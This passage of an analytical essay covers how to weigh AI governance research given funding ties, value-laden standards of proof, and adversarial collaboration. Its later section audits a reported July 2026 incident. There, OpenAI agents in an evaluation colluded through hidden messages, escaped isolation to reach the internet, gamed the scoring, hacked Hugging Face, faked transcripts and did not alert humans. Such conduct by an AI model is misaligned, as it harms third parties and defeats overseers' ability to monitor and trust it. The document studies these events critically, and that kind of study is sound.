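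Much of the available evidence concerns technical AI safety, which shares many donors and forums with AI governance. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, safety researchers often publish on LessWrong, the rationalists' online forum, because conferences take months and peer review in computer science is often poor. LessWrong hosts long, good-natured debates, but its offshoot for specialists, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people only after existing members have come to trust them, even if they work on alignment professionally. When the AI professor David Krueger asked non-academic safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from reporting this.

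AI governance researchers often publish reports on their own organisation's website, where no outside reviewer has to approve them. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) asked how the group could organise timely reviews of AI governance work. At last count, it had eight responses and no confirmed call.

The critics have trouble with venues too. Gebru and Torres published in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were struggling to get published, partly because reviewers found them too negative about the community. The contributors then reviewed each other's work. If reviewers really did reject sound papers for their tone, mainstream computer science fails Longino's test. But sympathetic colleagues are unlikely to have challenged the assumptions they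 shared.

The field's record on taking up criticism is mixed. Cremer wrote that *Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people tried to stop them from publishing. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost researchers their funding, though she and Kemp didn't know whether that was true. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, responded by publicly offering to fund in-depth criticism. Cremer later said that he and his team had shown no interest in pursuing her proposed reforms. The paper reappeared in 2024 in an academic collection, *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

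Defenders asked who else had suffered for criticising the movement. Critics answered that there would be few examples, because people who are afraid of losing their funding don't publish. This is a fair argument, but it makes a lack of examples weak evidence either way. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had dropped or softened a paper because of a funder. It should include those who depend on AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff reviewed papers there, mostly for how they would look, and that this influenced which projects people started.

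Shared standards are hard to maintain between groups that rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if researchers had paired up at random. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

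But these three percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves out everyone with work in both fields, who make up 51% of authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also sorted papers by keywords, so some of these people may only have used both fields' vocabulary. The divide is probably real but less complete than the 83% suggests. The study also covers technical conferences, not policy reports.

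The camps also disagree about what a good contribution looks like. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics researchers who share Deborah Raji's worry about distraction, and engineers who find calls for justice too vague to implement. Some safety researchers doubt their own side's standards. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* is by a technical safety researcher who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but it blames the community's problems partly on wrong ideas about peer review and the value of forum debates.

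The field looks weakest on equality of authority. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that funders and researchers in the San Francisco area are often friends, housemates or partners. Even if nobody abuses the money or the relationships, a researcher takes a risk by criticising a donor's favourite theory but not by defending it. Longino wouldn't count authority gained this way as earned by being good at the subject. Critics do have some power. Nelson, for example, helped write White House policy and published in *Science*. Critics can also find readers with little trouble, but they can't offer a young researcher three years of salary.

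### Do converts from outside settle it?

Defenders of the field can point out that people who never belonged to it have reached similar conclusions. The most famous are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had come to think digital minds might surpass ours, partly because thousands of copies of a model can instantly share what each one learns. Bengio changed his mind about these dangers in the months after ChatGPT came out. Both signed the 2023 open letter on extinction risk.

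Hinton and Bengio were familiar with the field's arguments. Hinton, quoted in the *New Yorker*'s 2015 profile of Bostrom, already doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones. Bengio praised Stuart Russell's 2019 book about controlling AI. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017 and was among the first donors to LawZero, the safety nonprofit he launched in 2025.

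But Goldman's question is whether Hinton and Bengio would have agreed even if the field were wrong. They had heard its arguments for years without warning of the danger, so they were not uncritical followers. They changed their minds after seeing what new models could do, which they were unusually well qualified to judge. Hinton was also casting doubt on his life's work, though at 75 he gave up less by leaving Google than a younger employee would have. His and Bengio's opinions in 2023 were therefore additional evidence that advanced AI could be dangerous. Bengio's statements since LawZero began are somewhat less independent.

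But defenders can choose which converts to cite. Suppose that AI isn't dangerous, but that each of 20 eminent researchers has a 10% chance of coming to fear it anyway. If they decide independently, there is a 61% chance that at least two will. We should also count the people who weren't persuaded, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same models.

A survey is better evidence because it doesn't start with people who are already convinced. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited took part, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI Impacts, and Cremer and Kemp doubted that we could learn from an earlier survey of machine learning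 researchers whether AI is an existential risk. Still, fear of AI clearly isn't confined to effective altruists.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate us as they became more capable. The movement that began about fifty years later therefore didn't invent this concern. But Wiener had never seen a modern AI system, and later writers on AI risk knew his work, so his warning doesn't independently confirm theirs.

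The converts also can't tell us whether the field has neglected other questions. Hinton and Bengio came from outside effective altruism, but they are computer scientists. When CNN asked Hinton in 2023 about the harms that Gebru had warned of, he said they weren't as existentially serious as machines taking over. He may be right, but his expertise is in neural networks, not in what happens to people when a biased system turns them down for a job or a loan.

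## How values set the standard of proof

When Hinton ranked a machine takeover above the harms that Gebru had warned of, he was partly judging how bad each would be. Judgements like this also affect how much evidence people want before they accept a claim or act on it. Two honest researchers with the same data can therefore reach different conclusions if one is more afraid of missing a danger and the other of raising a false alarm.

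### Drugs and belt buckles

The classic version of this argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner reasoned that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anybody had put the question to them that way. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

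Rudner's argument applies even to a perfect scientist with no bias. He knew that scientists' values affect which problems they choose and that their wishes can colour their results, but he didn't rely on these usual complaints about motives because he thought they made a weak case. A defender can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that a perfect scientist would have no bias.

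Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The evidence of its safety might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe serves one of them badly, but both can use a probability.

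Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks list their laws without probabilities.

Under Jeffrey's division of labour, AI governance researchers would estimate the chance of a disaster, and elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody voted for the researchers.

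### When to act

Jeffrey's rule for decisions is to choose the action with the best expected outcome. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to require a licence for advanced AI. It can make two mistakes:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence | no mistake | lose C |
| Don't require one | lose L | no mistake |

C is the cost of acting needlessly. L is the loss from failing to act, counting only harm that the licence would have prevented and subtracting what the licence would have cost. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected loss is (1−p) × C with a licence and p × L without one. The licence is the better choice when:

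> p > C ÷ (C + L)

Two groups could both put the risk at 20% and still disagree about the licence. The first thinks that failing to act would be nine times as bad as acting needlessly, so its threshold is 10% and it supports the licence. The second thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so its threshold is 50% and it opposes the licence. A new study would end their disagreement only if it moved both groups' estimates below 10% or above 50%.

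C and L also depend partly on facts. Economists can estimate what a licence would cost companies, for instance, but they can't tell us how to weigh that cost against a small chance of many deaths.

When L is very large, values almost entirely determine whether the licence is justified. Jeffrey observes that Pascal's wager, the argument for betting on God because the possible reward is so great, has the same form. A strong longtermist who counts the loss of all future generations might set L at a million times C, in which case a risk of about one in a million would justify the licence. But she should also ask whether the licence could itself make a catastrophe more likely, a fear Open Philanthropy had about regulation in 2020. If it could, C is enormous too, and the threshold may not be low.

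### Values inside the data

Jeffrey's proposal runs into trouble if values have already influenced the probability that scientists report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often have, and illustrates this with research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that had received different doses. Pathologists later examined the same slides of the female rats' livers twice more, first for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and then at the request of the paper industry. This is how many rats they thought had liver tumours:

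| Daily dose per kg of body weight | Dow, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings showed significantly more tumours at the two higher doses. But the 1990 reading made dioxin look much less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules as a result.

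The lower numbers weren't necessarily the paper industry's doing, because pathologists had adopted a new way of classifying liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s. Even with the new system, the seven experts who did the 1990 reading couldn't readily agree and took majority votes. Someone had to decide how to classify borderline cases. Calling them all harmless would probably miss some cancers, which could expose the public to too much dioxin, while calling them all cancerous might burden industry with needless rules. Concealing each rat's dose would help only partly, because livers from the higher doses often showed other damage that pathologists could recognise.

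Values also affect the choice of method and the interpretation of results. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect an effect as small as one extra cancer per hundred rats. Scientists who assume that dioxin is harmless below some dose may take the lack of a visible effect at the lowest dose as a sign of safety, while others attribute it to the small number of rats. Countries that assumed that a safe dose exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

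People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose graders read 100 of a model's answers to questions about weapons and find 10 that are clearly dangerous and 20 that are borderline. They could defensibly report that either 10% or 30% of the answers were dangerous. A politician who sees only the reported figure can't work out what it would have been if the borderline answers had been counted differently.

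In Douglas's account, values only help determine how much evidence is enough. They can't replace evidence, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid these choices by making more careful claims. In the dioxin case, they could report that pathologists found tumours in 36% to 70% of the rats on the highest dose, then calculate the risk both if there is a safe dose and if there isn't. They could also make a finding conditional on a value judgement, by saying what follows if a certain error rate is acceptable. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. His reasons are partly democratic, since he wants legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, to choose a society's goals.

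In later work that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that dismissing this possibility as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can weaken their claims until no reasonable doubt remains. But a claim can be certainly correct and still too weak to be useful, such as "The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is between 0% and 100%". Researchers who narrow the range accept some risk of error to make the claim useful, and they have to judge how much risk is worth taking. In practice Betz and Douglas hold similar positions because, as he points out, she also recommends conditional findings.

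### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Californian politicians were fighting over SB 1047, a safety bill for advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed a middle way between strong regulation against extreme risks and no regulation in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", because major laws based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

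Five months later, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made two objections in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, one about the burden of proof and the other about the authors' affiliations.

Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accepted that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive regulation, but saw it as a reason to adopt process regulation, such as requiring companies to register advanced models and report incidents, because this produces the missing evidence. They pointed out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Policymakers who wait for more evidence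 may never get it if the companies that hold it would suffer by publishing it.

Under the threshold rule, the two groups may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a needless ban on a type of model would be as bad as failing to ban a dangerous one, so the threshold for a ban is 50%. Needless registration might do only a nineteenth as much damage as failing to register a dangerous model, which makes the threshold for registration 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should then support registration and oppose the ban, a position both groups could accept. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured more transparency and said a registry might help.

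Each group leaves something out of the calculation, though. Those who demand strong evidence consider only how burdensome a policy is, but a burdensome law can have a low threshold if the harm it would prevent is much greater. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible compared with the long list of risks that AI poses to society. But registration would prevent only a small part of that harm, so L should include only that part.

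They disagree more clearly about rules that apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for the cut-offs that American and European policymakers had chosen, and wanted more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues would use such cut-offs now to decide who has to register, because a badly chosen cut-off would only give some companies unnecessary paperwork.

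Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess which of three calls for more evidence was about AI and which were about tobacco and climate change. The resemblance between the three is a good reason to ask people who want more evidence what would satisfy them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

The second objection was that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. The article listed only their universities and research institutes, although one was a vice president at Meta and the others had co-founded companies that new rules might affect, such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had other affiliations and that the article reflected their personal views, but they didn't name the companies.

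This is a fair complaint, because a legislator who sees seventeen experts urging caution is relying partly on their testimony. The ties are especially relevant to C, since someone whose company would pay for a needless rule has a reason to rate its cost highly. But the ties don't refute the argument about the burden of proof. They also don't explain why Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian signed the article. Both had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Casper and colleagues don't accuse either of them.

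The critics' ties deserve the same scrutiny. Krueger was at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, which received the Open Philanthropy grant in 2017. But an old grant to an employer is a much weaker tie than a stake in a company.

The seventeen authors do not seem to have answered the charge directly. In July 2025, however, they and three others published a longer article that disclosed many business interests, including some that Casper and colleagues hadn't mentioned, such as part-time work for Meta and consulting for Nvidia. They no longer asked for a high standard of evidence. They cited Casper and colleagues, warned that people have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. So the two sides moved closer on the burden of proof, but nobody had settled what to make of the affiliations.

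### Stating the weights

A funder's values affect a recommendation more directly than a measurement. Values can influence measurements, as in the case of the rat livers, and sponsors' interests show up in the results of drug trials. But other pathologists can examine the same slides, and a measurement doesn't prescribe an action. A recommendation always depends on some view of C and L, even if that view is unstated.

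A donor who funds researchers for their fear of human extinction will tend to choose ones who set L very high. These researchers may recommend a licence even if their estimate of the risk is exactly right, so the recommendation alone gives a critic no evidence that they have exaggerated the danger. A reader who cares less about extinction can keep their estimate and redo the calculation with her own weights.

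Researchers can make this easier by stating the weights they used. If the risk is 20%, for example, they could write that a licence is worth having for anyone who thinks failing to act would be more than four times as bad as acting needlessly. Betz recommends conditional findings like this, and they fit Rudner's view that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Opponents of the licence who accept the 20% would have to say they think failing to act is less than four times as bad. People could argue about that more productively than about whether the evidence is strong enough.

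A researcher who states her weights can still exaggerate the probability to get the policy she wants, so readers still have reason to ask where the 20% came from. But their doubts matter to the decision only if they move the estimate across a reader's threshold. Suppose a reader learns who funded the estimate and lowers her own estimate from 20% to 12%. If her threshold is 15%, she should now oppose the licence. If it is 10% or 50%, she should make the same choice as before.

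## How to check a conclusion without trusting its source

A reader who distrusts the source of a 20% risk estimate doesn't have to guess how much to discount it. She can work out which parts depend on the researchers' word, and doubt only those. Here is one way to do it, with the licensing law as the example:

1. State the claim exactly. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to check. "Requiring a licence for the most advanced models would make a catastrophe before 2040 less likely" is better, because it names a policy, an outcome and a date.
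2. Split the claim into facts, forecasts and values. Which companies the law covers is a matter of fact. Whether their models will become dangerous is a forecast, and whether more safety is worth a delay in useful products depends on values.
3. Mark what rests on public evidence and what rests on trust. Anyone can read the bill, but perhaps only a company's staff have seen its test results.
4. Look for agreement between people with opposed interests. If a company that would have to pay for a licence admits what campaigners say about its model, that is worth more than a second campaigner's agreement.
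5. Redo the analysis with the disputed assumptions changed. Halve the risk, double the cost or leave out the suspect study, and see whether the conclusion changes.
6. Discount only what still rests on trust.

Most source critiques start at step 6 and apply the discount to the whole claim.

### Replications, rival teams and scored forecasts

The simplest tool for checking the middle steps is replication, which means running a study again with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on repeats of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. The people who repeat a study don't have to be neutral, since they can't control what the new data will show. But if they copy a flawed design, they will probably repeat its mistake. A lot of AI governance research also contains no experiment to repeat.

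Another way to check a conclusion is to give the same data to many teams. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. If only one team had published, readers couldn't have known how much the result depended on that team's choices. Several teams could estimate the cost of a licence in the same way. This doesn't help if a company has picked the data, because the company can then mislead every team.

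Forecasts need a different check. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a rule in 1950 that scores a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

> Forecast of 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
>
> Forecast of 80%, and it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.16 if she reports 80%, but 0.20 if she reports 100%. So if she exaggerates because a donor pays her to sound more alarmed, she can expect a worse score.

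Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. One outcome also tells us little about whether a small probability was accurate. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 20%, then four times out of five it won't happen, and a forecaster who said 0.1% will get a better score than one who said 20%. Researchers can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, but someone who is good at predicting next year may not be good at predicting the end of the century.

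### When the two sides worked together

People who disagree can also design a study together and agree in advance on what would change their minds, which is called an adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better forecasts, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. FRI recruited them because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

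| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
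| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(The forecasts are group medians.)

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, and the sceptics hardly changed theirs. Many participants said even these changes weren't due to arguments they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

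Despite their different headline figures, both groups expected very powerful AI this century. A critic who thinks the concerned group has simply fallen for hype about what AI will be able to do is therefore also criticising a belief the sceptics held. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

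The participants' main task was to find questions, usually ones that would be resolved by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of long theoretical arguments, while a no would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer to one of the top questions should close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Near-term economic effects, though much debated, mattered little to either side.

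Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable, but it means the agreement of 11 people in a group was weaker evidence than 11 independent opinions would have been.

One commenter on the EA Forum thought the result should trouble the concerned group, because the group had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That failure is some evidence against the group's arguments, but it is weaker than it seems because FRI chose these superforecasters partly for their scepticism, and nobody knows how well their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

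Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. Those participants failed to persuade the sceptics and moved slightly towards them, an outcome that a donor seeking support for its fears would hardly have hoped for.

### Auditing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and instead of giving up, they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and they looked for ways to cheat. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

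The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, later argued that effective altruists had used the incident in a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down. It traced the personal and financial ties of almost everyone involved, including the people who investigated the incident for METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Ajeya Cotra at Coefficient Giving, and Ryan Greenblatt with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice group. Coefficient Giving was also one of Redwood's largest donors.

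The Stanford Review article makes several claims that need separating. It says that people with EA ties used the incident to argue for a slowdown, which is true, and there is nothing improper about citing a real event. It also says that they planned the campaign. It only hints that their alarm is unjustified, but it doesn't dispute that the incident happened, and it concedes that a slowdown might reduce existential risk. It also reports that over 1,200 agents were involved, which matches an estimate by the investigators whose independence it questions.

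The dates don't fit the idea that METR's findings set off the campaign. Congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and by July 28 an open letter calling for a slowdown had 1,300 signatures from employees of AI companies. The investigators didn't reach their agreement with OpenAI until July 29, and published on August 26. OpenAI itself had asked for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

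The best evidence of planning is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his September resignation online, so he had clearly arranged the publicity. But people who resign in protest often do that, and it has no bearing on what the agents did in July. To show a plan to exploit the incident, The Stanford Review would need something like messages between the people it names.

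The events of July are easier to establish because readers can compare three accounts: OpenAI's, Hugging Face's, and a joint report by METR and Redwood.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The two companies thus agree about the basic facts, although they have opposite interests in any dispute over blame. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This is a striking statement from an employee of the victim, but a claim about motive is harder to check than a stolen credential.

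OpenAI also admitted several things that Hugging Face could not have known. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident in July hadn't understood how much this mattered. Its longer technical report adds that an alert on June 27 led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop it. The company also found that its training had rewarded similar cheating, which then became more common. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that its staff saw warning signs and let the test continue, so these admissions deserve a lot of weight.

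Other statements in the technical report favour OpenAI. The company wrote that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, and that the safeguards in its products can make this kind of behaviour over 100 times less likely. The 100-fold figure comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments, and outsiders can't check either claim. Someone who mainly wants to know how dangerous OpenAI's public products are should discount these claims more than the report's admissions.

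The most quoted figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They estimated that 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They found that a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Readers can't check this themselves because the full transcripts aren't public.

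The two reports also differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI mostly describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions. Since most agents showed both interests, the reports differ largely in emphasis.

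The disagreement about tampering is more serious. Wijk and colleagues studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had faked parts of at least 96. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use records other than these transcripts. OpenAI could settle this by letting someone compare one of the 96 transcripts with what the monitors saw.

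Wijk and colleagues had reasons to be lenient as well as alarmed. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. So The Stanford Review may have found a bias towards alarm while overlooking one in the opposite direction, and we don't know which was stronger.

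They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and might have misled them without their noticing. These problems are a better reason to doubt the details than where anyone used to work.

The incident's significance is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in its summary and "an outlier scenario" in its technical report, published the same day. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last warning shot we get. The Stanford Review called it a "standalone cybersecurity incident", which fits poorly with OpenAI's admission that the behaviour began in May and the investigators' remark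 that agents at other companies have reportedly set up similar message boards. But we can't tell from either of these how likely a catastrophe is.

Suppose a reader trusts METR and Redwood so little that she rejects their whole report. She can no longer rely on the count of agents, the best evidence about the agents' motives or the finding about faked transcripts. She still knows that OpenAI's agents worked together without permission and broke into another company, and that staff had missed earlier signs. If she supported a slowdown because of those facts, she has no reason to change her mind. But if her reason was that agents can fake the records humans use to check on them, she should wait for OpenAI to resolve the disagreement about tampering.

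She could also accept everything in the report and still oppose a slowdown. She might think that better isolation of test environments would be enough, or that the benefits of faster progress are worth the risk. METR's funding is irrelevant to both views.

### Who audits the auditors?

Every auditor has funders and friends too. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987, for example, and David Sacks, who later attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", used to edit it. If we could accept a conclusion only after a neutral auditor had approved it, we would need another auditor to confirm that the first was neutral, and so on forever.

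The Stanford Review also says that FRI is "majority-funded by Coefficient Giving", but gives no figures. Coefficient Giving did pay for the adversarial collaboration, under its old name. That is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, because one project's funding doesn't show where most of the institute's income comes from. To verify the claim, one would need FRI's total income and the amount from each donor over the same period.

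But a critic can check some of the Forecasting Research Institute's work even if the claim is true. FRI has published its analysis code and the participants' forecasts, under aliases, in its *adversarial-collab* repository. A critic who suspects that FRI manipulated the 5% figure can recalculate it, and would have every reason to publicise a mistake, so hostile readers can do some of a neutral auditor's work. But they can't learn from these data whether other concerned experts, found without Open Philanthropy's help, would have given different forecasts.

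Rules fixed in advance also help, because they leave a biased person fewer choices. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI first gave the investigators transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After two visits they had about 285, which contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. On their third visit they got every transcript that matched a simple search, similar to one they had proposed. To test how complete the new set was, they drew 100 messages at random and matched 99 of them to an agent in it. They learned only then that some agents had faked parts of their transcripts. Someone who wanted to protect OpenAI could have hidden this more easily by picking transcripts one at a time than by applying the search.

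Somebody still has to choose the rules, and an honest answer to a narrow question can give readers the wrong impression of the whole. OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover nothing after July 13, although its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to cover both.

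Somebody also has to apply the rules. FRI's question about dangerous abilities depends on a verdict from METR or a similar group. If METR announces in 2029 that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, The Stanford Review might well dismiss the finding because of METR's ties. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing now on the test, the passing score and who will run it. They would still have to trust the people running the test, unless each side sent its own observer.

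Some evidence can't be public, because it would expose private data or help attackers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have full control over what they publish and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to wreckage and records when it investigates American plane crashes. Congress can influence the board through its budget, but an airline can't tell the board which days to investigate.

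## Which of the field's conclusions have held up

Anyone can check whether an old prediction came true, regardless of who funded the research behind it. Goldman lists track records among the evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts, and AI governance researchers have now been making predictions long enough to have a track record. But that record is easy to misrepresent, because critics and defenders can each pick the predictions that support their case.

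### Rules for scoring

These rules make rigging harder:

1. Quote the claim as its authors made it, with the date and how confident they were.
2. Check that the authors belong to the field.
3. Score what AI could do separately from the harm it did.
4. Give no credit for a claim that no outcome could have contradicted.
5. Count failures as well as successes, and score sceptics in the same way.

The first rule matters because publicity often leaves out a report's caveats. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) described ways that criminals and governments might misuse AI, and warned that its scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". The University of Cambridge, where several of the researchers worked, announced that they were forecasting "rapid growth in cyber-crime" over the next decade. Someone who scored the announcement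 would be grading a bolder claim than the report made.

But the rules can't remove hindsight. Anyone who picks cases in late 2026 already knows how most of them turned out, and people tend to remember the spectacular hits and misses.

### The 2018 warning about cyberattacks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came from this field. Its 26 authors included people at the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund it. Some authors worked elsewhere, including at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Endgame, a security company.

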